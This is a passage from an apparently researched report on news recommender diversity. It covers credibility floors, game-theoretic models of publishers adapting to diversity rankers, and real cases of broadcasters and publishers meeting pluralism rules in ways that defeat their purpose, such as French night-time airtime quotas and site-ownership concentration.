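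A diversity reranker could accidentally remove such protection. If a platform demotes low-credibility sources by lowering their relevance scores, a reranker with a high λ gives those demotions little weight, much as the newest-first feed did.

Demoting like-minded sources on Facebook reduced exposure to misinformation, probably because people who see misinformation there mostly get it from their own side. Nyhan and colleagues note that feeds mostly contain accounts that users already follow, few of which are cross-cutting. A news aggregator that looks for opposing articles draws on a much wider pool, including outlets that the reader's friends would never share. The result is good evidence that less like-minded content need not mean more misinformation, but weak evidence about what an equal quota would bring in.

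These averages also hide large differences between users. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) found in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* that most people saw little from untrustworthy sources. Such sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, but 23% of users received nearly 80% of all content from these sources, according to misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026).

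### Experiments on feeds since 2020

X's algorithm made some feeds more politically mixed while showing much less news. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned 4,965 US users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. For some users, a browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that each feed would show them. Posts from news organizations appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed, and posts from political activists 27% more often.

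Conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political posts in Democrats' feeds with the algorithm and 5.4% without it. If posts are classified only as conservative or not, the algorithm raised entropy from 0.30 to 0.45 bits, which a diversity dashboard would have recorded as an improvement. The comparison counts types of account, not their reliability, and an activist can be accurate.

A more recent experiment did diversify feeds, but only with credible sources. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025, and compared five ranking algorithms with the platforms' own. One of the five, Add News, inserted stories from 95 credible and ideologically varied news organizations until news made up as much as 15% of the feed. It reduced hostility between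 supporters of the two parties by 0.044 standard deviations, one of the two largest effects in the experiment. It didn't measurably improve participants' knowledge of the news, and they reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

Add News shows that a recommender can add ideological variety without using bad sources if someone has vetted the source list. The experiment had no version without vetting, so it cannot show how much the vetting mattered.

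*Trustworthy Misinformation Mitigation with Soft Information Nudging* (2019) simulated recommending somewhat better sources that readers were likely to trust. The quality of the readers' news slowly improved, and hyperpartisan readers eventually read less partisan news as a side effect. The recommender increased variety by optimizing for quality, whereas a diversity reranker optimizes for variety directly. The paper acknowledges that its simulation supports only limited conclusions.

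### Audience diversity as a sign of quality

Some diversity signals are higher for better sources. Bhadani and colleagues measured the political diversity of each site's audience as the variance in visitors' self-reported partisanship, on a scale from 1 (strong Democrat) to 7 (strong Republican). After adjusting for a site's average partisanship, the correlation between this variance and the site's NewsGuard reliability score was 0.38. The link was much stronger for sites with mostly Republican visitors, where one standard deviation more diversity was associated with 13.1 more points on NewsGuard's 100-point scale, compared with 2.8 more points for sites with mostly Democratic visitors.

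In one study, researchers added audience diversity to a standard collaborative filter and ranked sites for each person. The sites in the new lists were more trustworthy than those in the standard filter's lists at every length tested, and the new lists predicted visits almost as well. The improvement was largest for people who had been reading the least trustworthy sites. The researchers could only rank sites each person had already visited, so the results don't show whether people would click on unfamiliar ones.

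Audience diversity is a property of a single source, while the metrics in earlier sections are properties of a list. If one site's visitors are half 1s and half 2s, and another's are half 6s and half 7s, a page with an article from each has the maximum entropy for two outlets labeled left and right, but each audience has a variance of only 0.25. Two articles from mainstream sites whose visitors are spread evenly from 1 to 7 have an entropy of 0 if both sites are labeled "centre", but each site's audience has a variance of 4. Ranking by audience diversity would therefore tend to keep out partisan sites like the one that published Z, but it wouldn't ensure that a page contains opposing arguments.

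Audience diversity is also a proxy for reliability, and optimizing it has its own risks. The variance in visitors' partisanship is highest, at 9, when half of a site's visitors are strong Democrats and half are strong Republicans, so a site that one side reads and the other visits to mock would score well. Bhadani and colleagues raise the possibility that someone could use fake accounts to make an audience look mixed, though they expect platforms to be able to detect many of them. A correlation of 0.38 also leaves about 86% of the remaining variation in reliability unexplained.

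Measuring whole sites causes another error. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* argues that site-level measures label highly partisan material as moderate or mixed, especially on YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. A conspiracy video on YouTube, for example, would be rated as mixed because YouTube's audience is broad.

Bhadani and colleagues found no consistent difference between left and right in how many trustworthy sites their method wrongly dropped. That check doesn't cover outlets that serve one community. A reliable newspaper for immigrant tenants might have few Republican readers, and ranking by audience diversity would push it down along with conspiracy sites.

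### The dispute over false balance

Journalists call it false balance when coverage gives two claims equal weight although the evidence strongly favours one. A recommender that aims for equal exposure to each side can produce this automatically. Opponents of a rent cap deserve space because the policy is partly a question of values. But if the recommender represents "the other side" with an outlet claiming that the council secretly plans to seize homes, it presents that factual claim as something reasonable people dispute.

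People who want a quality floor would exclude low-credibility articles before the reranker diversifies. Their best argument, which holds even if Z misleads no one, is that Z takes O1's slot. Readers then never see the serious case against the cap, and a conspiracy theorist represents the cap's opponents. Deliberative theorists have a further reason to want a floor, since they ask for reasoned argument as well as equal space.

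Critics of credibility floors reply that the ratings assess outlets rather than the arguments they publish. NewsGuard's criteria include accountability and financial transparency, so a tenants' newsletter that doesn't disclose its funders would lose points even if its reporting were accurate. Positions that large newsrooms ignore may appear first in small or badly run outlets, so a floor could remove legitimate dissent along with falsehoods. This concern fits the critical model best.

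The political imbalance in the ratings makes the dispute harder to settle. Right-leaning outlets may have lower scores because they publish more false stories, because raters judge them more harshly, or both. Studies that use the ratings to define quality can't separate these explanations. Bagchi and colleagues got similar results with NewsGuard and with Media Bias/Fact Check, another rating service. This suggests that the choice of service matters little, but the two services could still share a bias.

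Critics can also point to an experiment by Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues, who cut untrustworthy sources in participants' feeds by about 70% for three months around the 2020 election. They found no measurable effect on beliefs or attitudes, even among people who had seen a lot of such content. If the material does so little harm, a floor that risks removing dissent is harder to justify. Rizoiu's UTS article gives reasons for caution. The treatment removed only about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user viewed each day, and Meta's emergency measures had already cleaned up everyone's feed. The finding also doesn't weaken the complaint that Z displaces O1, because it concerns only what people believe.

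The disagreement narrows after checking whether a floor removes a whole position or only one version of it. In the rent-cap pool, the floor removes Z but keeps all three serious positions. Without O1, the same floor would leave no article against the cap, and an editor would have to commission one, accept the gap or let Z in.

### What a floor does to the score

A credibility floor can make a good list score worse on a diversity metric. In the pool of 50 articles, the floor removes eight, leaving 38 for the cap and four against, so a list of ten can no longer split evenly. The closest possible split is six to four, which has a divergence of 0.085 from the equal target. The unfiltered list had a divergence of 0, but it included at least one low-credibility article. A developer who watched only the metric would conclude that the floor had done harm.

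A reflective target changes with the pool. Articles against the cap make up 20% of the pool before the floor is applied and 9.5% after, so a list of ten should now contain one of them instead of two. The developer can keep the old proportions and fill both places with serious articles, but then low-credibility outlets still influence how much space each side gets.

Rating errors matter most for positions that few articles support. If a floor wrongly rejects 10% of serious articles, the case against the cap has a 10% chance of disappearing, because only O1 makes it. The case for the cap has three articles, so its chance of disappearing is 0.1% if the errors are independent. It would make sense for editors to review rejected articles by hand when a position is about to lose its last article.

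Instead of removing Z, developers could leave it in the pool but give it no diversity credit. Z would then compete on relevance alone and stay in sixth place, and O1 would be the only article that could fill the slot for opponents. Warning labels are an even milder option, but *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* found that NewsGuard's labels did little, on average, to improve the quality of the news people read.

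### Who decides

A newspaper's editors set the minimum standard for its site when they decide what to publish. On a platform, several groups often contribute to that decision. Stray and colleagues relied on outside experts' ratings for the Add News sources. For another of their algorithms, a language model scored posts on qualities such as conspiratorial content, and team members chose the cutoffs by labeling examples. That algorithm also dropped strongly partisan posts at both ends of the political spectrum, so it excluded some viewpoints as well as some falsehoods.

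Their Diverse Approval algorithm used agreement instead of expert ratings. A language model estimated from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging a post would be to an average Republican and an average Democrat, and a post qualified only if it scored at least 3 with both. The researchers did not systematically validate these estimates. A forceful article for the rent cap that scored 5 with Democrats and 2 with Republicans would fail, as would O1 if it scored 2 with Democrats and 5 with Republicans, while a bland explainer with two 3s would pass. This kind of minimum score keeps out Z, but it can also keep out the opposing arguments that a diverse page is meant to show.

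The researchers expanded the list of news outlets behind Diverse Approval during the experiment, on 26 October 2024, ten days before the election. They used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check to include a broader range of political slants.

Meta counted a source as untrustworthy after fact-checking partners caught it posting falsehoods twice. According to Rizoiu, those partners published only about 300 US fact-checks in January 2020, and software then matched the verdicts to other posts. Sources that nobody checked counted as trustworthy. Researchers have measured this gap in fact-checking only for COVID vaccines, where unflagged misleading posts had an estimated 46 times the total impact of those that fact-checkers flagged.

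Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025. Its replacement, Community Notes, lets users attach corrections to posts, but these usually appear after a post has spread widely. The researchers who tested removing untrustworthy sources say the same intervention is no longer possible there.

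## Formal models of publishers who respond to diversity ranking

The calculations so far have held the candidate pool fixed, but publishers who want readers have good reason to write what the reranker chooses. Economists and computer scientists account for this by modelling publishing as a game. Each publisher, or "creator" on a video platform, decides what to publish, the ranking rule assigns slots based on those decisions, and each publisher's payoff depends on the resulting exposure. Changing the ranking rule therefore changes what is worth publishing.

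Most of these models are analyzed by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no publisher can gain by changing only their own. If a game has none, some publisher always has a reason to rewrite, so the pool of content keeps changing. Most of the work concerns web search, video or restaurant listings and needs some adapting to apply to news.

### Copying the top result

When a ranking rewards only relevance, publishers tend to copy whatever ranked first. *Search results diversification in competitive search* (Mordo, Reinman and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which students competed to get documents ranked highly for a query. The students didn't know the ranking rule, so they imitated past winners. In a later experiment, researchers planted documents at the top that were irrelevant or covered only one side of the query, and the players' documents developed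 the same faults. *Driving the Herd* (2021) warns that authors, more than search engines, may use this effect to steer what others write.

Mordo and colleagues asked whether diversity ranking weakens the copying. In their model, each document is a point on a line from 0 to 1. The most relevant document ranks first, and documents less than a distance α from it rank below all those further away, much as in MMR with a heavy weight on diversity. Publishers receive a payoff of 1 for first place, a smaller payoff for second, and nothing for any other place. They don't know the ranking rule, but they can rule out some possibilities after each round of rankings.

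Because publishers lack the information that a Nash equilibrium assumes, Mordo and colleagues use a different kind of stable state, in which each publisher minimizes their largest possible regret. Regret here means the extra payoff a publisher would have earned if they had known the ranking rule. They prove that every round has such a state. At some point, some publishers stop competing for first place and aim for second, which a near-copy of the winner can't get. In ranking competitions the researchers ran, diversified ranking led to less copying and more varied content than relevance ranking did.

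The model rewards publishers for being different enough from the winner, whether or not the difference is useful. Suppose the winner is at 0.5, the threshold α is 0.2, and relevance falls with distance from the winner. The best positions for competing for second place are 0.3 and 0.7, exactly at the threshold. A document at 0.1 would add more variety but rank lower. If the ranker measures similarity by wording, a publisher could clear the threshold by copying G1 and replacing enough words with synonyms.

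### Coverage and novelty

*Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes two standard greedy algorithms for diversifying rankings. Both assume that a query has several aspects, such as the price and colour of a phone, and that each article has a similarity s between 0 and 1 to each aspect.

xQuAD favours articles on aspects that the list has not yet covered:

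λ × E[s] + (1 − λ) × E[s × (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…]

E is the average over aspects, weighted by how many readers want each one, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the similarities of articles already ranked. xMMR instead favours articles that differ from those above them:

λ × E[s] + (1 − λ) × min E[(s − s′)²]

The minimum is over the articles already ranked, each with similarity s′. In both formulas, λ is the weight on relevance. A publisher's payoff is the expected gain to readers from the article in its slot, E[s × (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…] for xQuAD and E[s × min (s − s′)²] for xMMR.

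In the rent cap example, positions lie on a line from 0 (for the cap) to 1 (against), half the readers want each end, and similarity is one minus the squared distance. An article at 0 has a similarity of 1 to what one half wants and 0 to what the other half wants, for an average of 0.5. An article at 0.5 has a similarity of 0.75 to both, so it ranks first. Because it covers both sides equally, the coverage credit of every later article is multiplied by 0.25. A second article at 0.5 then gets a credit of 0.19, while an article at either end gets 0.125, so copying the first article gets more credit than taking a side.

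Reinman and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the aspects are symmetric around their average. The average position is then every publisher's best choice whatever the others do, so all of them write the same article, although the ranker includes an explicit diversity term. The researchers suggest that the cause is xQuAD's focus on coverage over novelty. A reader gains nothing from an identical second article, but the formula credits it with 0.19. (The model also can't tell whether an article at 0.5 explains both cases or is too vague to make either.)

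When the aspects are lopsided, the pool may never settle. Reinman and colleagues give an example with three publishers, λ at 0.5, and three quarters of the readers at one end. In rent-cap terms, let that majority want the case for the cap. Publisher 1, who wins ties, always does best at 0.25. The other two can then chase each other in a loop:

| Stage | Publisher 2's position | Publisher 3's position | Publisher 2's payoff | Publisher 3's payoff |
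|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher 2 writes for the neglected minority | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.152 | 0.013 |
| Publisher 3 moves slightly closer to the majority and takes the second slot | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.020 | 0.152 |
| After many such moves, publisher 2 reaches the top-scoring position for the second slot | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.119 | 0.040 |
| Publisher 3 gives up the second slot and writes for the minority | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.119 | 0.064 |

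Publisher 2 then has no close rival, returns to 0.75 for a payoff of 0.152, and the loop starts again. The loop occurs because score and payoff are mismatched. Readers gain most from a second article at 0.75, but the ranker's relevance term moves the best-scoring position to 0.33. At one stage all three articles lean towards the cap, and at another two of them lean against it, so the result of an audit of the pool's diversity would depend on when it was done.

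xMMR prevents exact copies, because an article identical to one above it earns nothing. With two publishers, the game always has an equilibrium in which the articles differ. In the evenly split rent-cap example, the first publisher writes at 0.5 and the second does best at about 0.11 or 0.89. The page then has a middling article and a strongly one-sided one, and nothing in the formula asks for the missing side. With three publishers an equilibrium may not exist, even when the aspects are symmetric.

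To fix this, Reinman and colleagues rank articles directly by what readers gain from them, without a separate relevance term, and an equilibrium then always exists. In the lopsided example, 0.75 becomes the position with both the highest score for the second slot and the highest payoff, so publisher 2 stays there. Publisher 3 does best by repeating publisher 1's article at 0.25. When the researchers applied the coverage version to thousands of randomly generated cases, no article was repeated in 99% of them. With symmetric aspects, the coverage version still makes all publishers write the same thing, while the novelty version guarantees that they don't.

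The modeled publishers know exactly how the ranker works, can write any article at no cost, compete over one query, and never lower the quality of their work. The analysis also treats a pair of articles as either diverse or not, so articles at 0.74 and 0.75 count as a diverse pair. The instability result is the more robust warning for news, because it shows that a diversity term can set off constant rewriting even among honest, well-informed publishers.

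### When readers change too

In the models above, readers' interests are fixed. *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) models users and creators who adapt to each other. Each user and each creator is represented by an arrow of length 1, and the angle between two arrows measures how well they match. After every recommendation, a user turns towards a creator they like or away from one they dislike. Creators turn towards users who like them and away from those who don't.

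The main theorem has four conditions:

- Every creator always has at least some fixed chance, p₀ > 0, of reaching every user.
- Users' update rate is below 1/2.
- Creators' update rate is at most half the users' rate multiplied by the smallest effect that a liked or disliked recommendation can have on a user.
- Creators respond to whether users like them, but not to how much.

From almost any starting point, everyone then ends up in one cluster or in two exactly opposite ones, however many dimensions of taste the model includes. The proof shows that some finite sequence of recommendations leads to this outcome and always has a positive probability. Clusters never break up once they form, so the system eventually reaches this outcome and stays there.

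The theorem gives no speed of convergence, which Lin and colleagues leave as an open question. The proof relies on tiny probabilities. For the 50 creators and 100 users in their main simulation, p₀ is about 0.0027, and the bound on the probability of one particular round of recommendations is p₀ to the power of 100, or about 10⁻²⁵⁷. This bound alone would allow polarization to take longer than any platform will exist.

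In the simulations it was much faster. Lin and colleagues placed creators and users at random in ten dimensions, ran 1,000 steps, and repeated this 100 times. Both update rates were 0.1, which violates the theorem's third condition, but nearly all the runs polarized anyway. The researchers then limited each user's recommendations to the k best-matching creators:

| Creators each user could see (k) | Average distance between creators | Polarization score | Variety in each user's recommendations |
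|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (all) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| 25 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.17 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

The polarization score is 1 when all creators are identical or opposite. Fifty creators pointing in random directions would score about 0.27, so the narrowest recommendations left the pool about as varied as it started. Lin and colleagues also prove that showing only the top k of n creators makes stable states with n/k clusters possible, such as five clusters when n is 50 and k is 10, though the system may not reach them. On MovieLens data with 2,000 creators and 2,000 users, the polarization score also fell from 1.00 to 0.27 when k was reduced from 2,000 to 100.

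Diversity bonuses don't prevent polarization, because they leave every creator a chance of reaching every user. The small share of random traffic that some platforms add to explore users' interests doesn't prevent it either. The more evenly a system spreads its recommendations, the more similar the creators' audiences become, and creators with the same audience drift in the same direction.

On MovieLens, a stronger diversity bonus raised both the average distance between creators and the polarization score, so a platform that tracked only average distance would conclude that the bonus was working. Average distance is a form of ILD, which favors a split between two distant extremes. Two opposite clusters of equal size are 2 apart and have no distance inside them, so the average distance is about 1. In the table above, the fully polarized system therefore has a higher average distance than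 the much less polarized system with k = 20.

Showing only the top k narrows what readers see. The 0.42 in the first row means that users got about 12% of their recommendations from the opposite cluster. With a k of 10 they got practically none, although the pool as a whole was far more varied. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. On a news site, their remedy would protect the supply of viewpoints but reduce readers' exposure to them.

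*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) finds that when a platform targets only user satisfaction and users don't influence one another, their opinions cluster around creators, and recommending any creator other than the one closest to a user's opinion lowers satisfaction. The paper proposes basing recommendations on the average opinion of a user's social contacts. Including more distant contacts increases diversity but lowers satisfaction further.

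A single vector represents a newspaper poorly, since a newspaper can print opposing columns on the same day. Real readers also have traits that no recommender changes. Polarization weakened when Lin and colleagues fixed some dimensions of each user's taste, and they suggest that such fixed traits may explain why real platforms are less polarized than the theorem predicts.

### Rewarding creators who differ

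A recommender could anticipate how creators will respond and choose its scores accordingly. Eilat and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Performative Recommendation*, train a ranker on two goals at once, accuracy on today's items and diversity among the items that creators will offer after they see the new scores. Each creator tries to raise their item's average score among the users who might see it, and pays a cost for changing it. The cost is α times the squared distance moved. The best response has a simple form, in which the new item points in the direction of

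(average direction of the audience) + 2α × (old item)

A creator moves halfway towards the audience when α is 0.5, most of the way when it is 0.1, and barely at all when it is 2.

How much a ranker can diversify what creators publish depends on how much their audiences overlap. If creators can change their items without penalty, two with the same potential audience end up with identical items under any ranker. If each also has even one potential user whom the other lacks, some ranker can make their items as different as the diversity measure allows. Many news aggregators are close to the first case, because software can score every article for every reader.

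Eilat and Rosenfeld tested the method on Yelp reviews by 236 users of 1,520 restaurants, simulating the restaurants' responses over ten rounds of retraining. With α at 0.1, a ranker trained only for accuracy lost about 40% of its lists' diversity, and reranking with MMR helped only slightly. The ranker that anticipated responses kept diversity steady or raised it a little, and lost at most 0.02 in accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. When allowed to drop to an accuracy of 0.9, it doubled the initial diversity, while a ranker that rewarded diversity without anticipating responses kept only about 80% of it at the same accuracy. With α at 2, that simpler ranker eventually caught up, because items changed so little between rounds.

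The gain lasted only as long as the reward. When Eilat and Rosenfeld switched the reward off after five rounds, diversity dropped immediately.

Applying this to news raises two problems. First, the experiment measured diversity as distance between features such as cuisine and noise level. For articles, the natural equivalent is embedding distance, which a newsroom could raise by replacing a second article on housing with a recipe. Second, the ranker steers creators by adjusting its estimates of what users like. An aggregator using this method would sometimes have to overstate a reader's interest in one position to push an outlet towards it, and editors might reasonably regard that as interference.

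### Effort in a protected slot

Publishers have no reason to do careful work in any of these models. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) considers an algorithm that shows viewers only their preferred category, regardless of quality. Creators then gain nothing from effort, and quality collapses. A diversity reranker that reserves a slot for one position creates a similar incentive. If O1 is the only article against the rent cap, it gets the slot whether its author spent a week on it or an hour.

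Rewarding quality isn't enough to get high-quality content if the recommender learns slowly. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues study LinHedge and LinEXP3, two standard algorithms that learn from past results which producers to recommend. Producers put in effort up front and value later recommendations less than immediate ones.

Suppose LinHedge is the recommender and effort p has an effort cost of p². An article with effort p raises the producer's chance of each later recommendation by at most 0.9 × η × p, where η is the learning rate and the algorithm picks at random 10% of the time. If each later round counts for 90% of the one before, all future rounds together are worth as much as nine current rounds. The total gain is at most 8.1 × η × p, so effort is worthwhile only up to p = 8.1η. This limit is 0.81 at a learning rate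 of 0.1 and 0.081 at 0.01. Standard versions of these algorithms lower the learning rate over time, which drives effort towards zero.

Hu and colleagues propose that the recommender stop recommending any producer whose work falls below a threshold. If the threshold is too high, producers will accept the penalty and stop trying. With the same costs and discounting, the highest workable threshold is just under 0.67 for two producers and 0.30 for ten, because each of ten producers can expect only a tenth of the recommendations. A more elaborate version gives each producer a separate standard, so that they specialize in different groups of users instead of competing for the average user.

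Hu and colleagues say that real platforms are unlikely to run these exact algorithms. They also assume that producers plan all their content in advance. Their remedies require a platform that can see the quality of every item, and would permanently drop a producer after one weak piece. On a news site, that could remove the only outlet that argues for a minority position.

### Why the models disagree

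All of these models imply that a list's diversity score today poorly predicts the pool that publishers will supply later. Wang, Xu and Li (2025), in *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare*, found a similar result in a different setting, where the best way to estimate users' tastes for fixed content was no longer best once creators competed.

Diversity ranking helps in some models but not in others. MMR-style ranking reduces copying in the model by Mordo and colleagues but barely slows the loss of diversity in Eilat and Rosenfeld's simulation. The results differ because publishers in the first model compete for slots in the list, which the ranker assigns after applying the diversity penalty, so copying makes a publisher less likely to get one. In the second, publishers try to raise their relevance scores, which reranking leaves unchanged, so they have no reason to write anything different. Creators in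 the model by Lin and colleagues adapt to their audiences, and a diversity bonus makes those audiences more alike.

A news reranker would therefore change what outlets write only if they can see which slots it gives them and earn something from those slots. Salaried reporters at a newspaper that reranks its own articles may hardly notice the reranker, but an outlet that depends on an aggregator for traffic probably would. Of the studies described here, only the ranking competitions observed people responding to a ranker, and they don't show how real publishers have behaved.

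### Gaming or diversifying

In each of these models, an article is a point in space, and a publisher responds by moving that point, which means changing the article itself. Reinman and colleagues also rule out changes that harm quality. None of the models can represent a newsroom changing an article's tag without changing its text, which is the easiest way to game a diversity metric.

A practical test is whether a move adds a serious position that readers could not find before. Suppose the publisher of G2, one of the three articles for the rent cap, wants a better chance of winning a diversity slot:

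| What the publisher does with G2 | Score that can rise | Serious positions in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Retags it from "housing" to "politics" | Topic entropy | 3 |
| Rewords it to share less vocabulary with G1 | Text distance | 3 |
| Replaces it with a travel guide | Topic entropy, text distance | 3 |
| Replaces it with a new conspiracy theory | Position count | 3 |
| Replaces it with a serious case for rent subsidies | Position count | 4 |

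Only the last move diversifies the debate, although a site that values breadth of topics may welcome the travel guide. This test doesn't depend on intentions. Rewording an article raises text distance without adding a position, whether an editor does it for clarity or to fool the ranker.

An outlet might also argue a position only because the slot is open. If the argument is good, deliberative theorists would have little objection, since readers get a real argument that the pool lacked. Critical theorists would object, because a large publisher that writes on behalf of tenants from a minority group may take the slot that those tenants could have filled.

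The publishers in the xQuAD loop keep switching sides. Each new article is a real change, but readers would soon stop trusting an outlet whose position on rents followed the rankings. Reinman and colleagues don't model this loss of trust, and Mordo and colleagues make the penalty for changing a document negligible. In Eilat and Rosenfeld's simulations, higher penalties made content change more slowly and smoothly, so a newsroom's reluctance to reverse its position would probably dampen the swings.

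## How publishers have responded to ranking rules in practice

Normative diversity metrics are still mostly research tools, and none of the studies described so far observed a publisher gaming one in a live news product. The evidence on how publishers might respond therefore comes from similar rules, such as limits on repeated sources and quotas for political speech.

Many journalists don't see ranking as their concern. For *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 media professionals in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. An editor at a commercial news organization called recommendation "not my business", and a journalist in China said it was better to ask the platforms who sees which video. Interviewees at broadcasters with their own apps did discuss how to make recommendations more diverse. Owners and audience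 teams may think differently from reporters. In *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, Carragher (2026) notes that publishers are already rewriting their distribution and search strategies to get more citations from AI systems.

### Filling a quota at night

The closest parallel to gaming a viewpoint metric comes from French broadcasting, where a 2017 rule measures pluralism in minutes of airtime. Channels must give a third of their political airtime to the president, ministers and their colleagues, and divide the rest fairly among the parties according to how representative they are.

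Blocman (2023), in *Broadcaster must take broadcast times and conditions into account*, describes what the regulator (then the CSA, now Arcom) found at the news channel CNews in October and November 2021. CNews had broadcast 82% of the government's speaking time, and 53% of that of the left-wing party La France Insoumise (LFI), between midnight and 5:59am. Between 6am and midnight, the government got 8.6% of the airtime and LFI got 3.7%.

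If those daytime figures are shares of political speech, and the government got exactly its required third over the whole day, every 100 minutes of political speech divide roughly like this:

| Speakers | 6am to midnight | Midnight to 5:59am | Whole day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 6.0 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| LFI | 2.6 | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| Everyone else | 61.2 | 0.0 | 61.2 |
| Total | 69.8 | 30.2 | 100 |

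If practically no other politicians spoke at night, and the night audience was a twentieth the size of the daytime audience, the government accounted for only about 10% of the political speech that viewers heard, although it had its full third of the minutes. A diversity metric without a rank discount has the same weakness, because it counts an article at the bottom of the list as much as one at the top.

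CNews challenged the regulator's formal notice in court. The Council of State, France's highest administrative court, agreed that no rule explicitly mentioned the time of day. But it held in January 2023 that the rule was meant to help viewers form opinions, so a channel could not satisfy it mainly with speeches broadcast when few people were watching. Blocman reports no finding that CNews had scheduled the speeches this way on purpose.

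The same pattern later appeared at a public broadcaster. According to Electron Libre's *RN sur France Inter*, Arcom found that two Radio France stations had broadcast most of the airtime for the National Rally (RN), a far-right party, between midnight and 5:59am, with nearly 60% on France Inter and more than 70% on France Info. The figures cover the first quarter of 2026, according to Ballard's written question to the culture minister, *Respect du pluralisme sur les antennes de l'audiovisuel public*. Radio France blamed an unintentional technical error after a change of software in January, according to franceinfo's *L'Arcom met en demeure Radio France pour "sous-représentation" du RN en journée* (2026). If that is right, a broadcaster can unintentionally meet an airtime count in a way that defeats its purpose.

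Arcom has also adopted a measure closer to viewpoint exposure. *Plurality of thought and opinion* (2026) explains that since July 2024 the regulator has assessed the views of everyone on air, including presenters and commentators, and looked for a "manifest and persistent imbalance". For a case against CNews, Arcom examined 168 hours of news programmes from March 2025. It chose the most-watched programmes, so the sample covered under a quarter of the month's hours but more than half of the channel's audience. For each topic, it assessed which viewpoints speakers expressed and how much space opposing views got. It concluded that a single interpretation of the news predominated, centred on security, immigration and Islam, and issued a formal notice in June 2026.

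When a regulator judges the viewpoints a channel airs, the channel will find it harder to satisfy the rule with a few hours of speeches at night, but it has more room to dispute the result. CNews said it would challenge Arcom's notice in court, citing its editorial independence, according to Internazionale's *French watchdog orders conservative news channel CNews to comply with pluralism rules* (2026). Arcom's head replied that the regulator's role was not to police opinions.

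### Several sites, one owner

Search engines and aggregators often limit how many results come from one source. Since June 2019, Google has usually shown no more than two results from the same site among the top results of an ordinary search, though it makes exceptions for especially relevant pages. It generally counts subdomains as part of the main site, so a publisher can't get extra results by moving its sport section to a new subdomain.

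A limit of two results per site does not limit the results per owner, because one company can own several sites. A company with five sites could fill all ten places in a list of ten. The entropy over sites would then be 2.32 bits, the maximum for five sites, but the entropy over owners would be 0.

In May 2024 Google began enforcing a policy against "site reputation abuse". Some well-known publishers had hosted coupons or product reviews from other companies, and these pages ranked highly because of the publisher's reputation. Several businesses could therefore be counted as one source. In November 2024 Google tightened the policy so that a publisher's own involvement in the pages no longer excused them. Google describes the policy as protection against spam, but publishers complained that it cut off legitimate income. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into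 whether Google was treating publishers fairly.

Operators can create many social network pages even more easily than they can create many websites. Giglietto, Righetti and colleagues reported in 2020 that networks of Italian Facebook pages and groups had repeatedly shared the same political news links almost simultaneously before the 2018 and 2019 elections. A feed that counted each page as a source would have treated those shares as independent recommendations.

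Counting outlets overstates the number of independent owners even where nobody is trying to evade a rule. Carragher matched 9,761 news sites to their owners using Wikipedia and Wikidata, then calculated the concentration of web traffic in 77 countries with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). Grouping sites by owner raised the HHI by a median factor of 1.30, so a market that looks like ten equal outlets typically has the concentration of fewer than eight equal owners.

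In the 42 countries with the best data, the median market had the equivalent of 5.8 equal owners, and the four largest owners got 72% of the traffic. The number of owners can be a misleading measure of concentration. The United Kingdom has 215 identified owners and Türkiye has 26, but the British market is more concentrated because the BBC gets 40% of the traffic there.

These figures have a large margin of error. The ownership labels cover 29% of news sites and 70% of traffic, and Carragher found that countries with poorer label coverage tended to look more concentrated. The study also treats all of a country's state-controlled outlets as having one owner.

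A recommender that counted owners would need up-to-date labels. When Carragher compared the dataset with an independent directory of US newspapers, the listed owners matched for 73.5% of the 638 sites in both. Counting the previous owner as a match raised agreement to 93.6%, so many of the errors involved sites that had recently been sold.

Newly sold sites are also the ones whose coverage is changing fastest. Carragher and Carley tracked acquired US news sites and compared them with similar sites that had not been sold. They found a sustained drop in independence within six months at 54% of the acquired sites, compared with 26% of the others. This measure of independence excludes coverage common to the whole market. Within a year, sites that began as newspapers had closed 83% of the gap between their coverage and their new owner's. The gap did not close at all in eleven deals that regulators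 blocked or companies abandoned.

Under a ranking rule based on outlets, the number of sources would not have changed during those months. But the study is observational, and chains may buy sites that were already becoming more like the sites they own. It also concerns only which events sites cover, and two sites can report the same event from opposing positions.

### Copied and rewritten stories

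An aggregator can try to catch this by counting duplicated articles, but duplication is a poor guide to an owner's influence. Independent newsrooms look alike when they run the same news agency stories. Carragher and Carley also found the opposite error, in which an owner's influence goes undetected. After acquisitions, their measure of independence fell, but a simpler measure that counted all shared coverage as dependence did not, because the new owners' influence appeared in choices specific to the group.

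One site's choice of front-page events gave about 40 times as much information about the other's when the two had the same owner as when they were matched at random. For the choice of which events to cover at all, the figure was about 20 times. These multiples are large partly because unrelated sites overlap very little. When two sites had the same owner and broadcast network, one site's coverage accounted for about 12% of the information in the other's choice of events.

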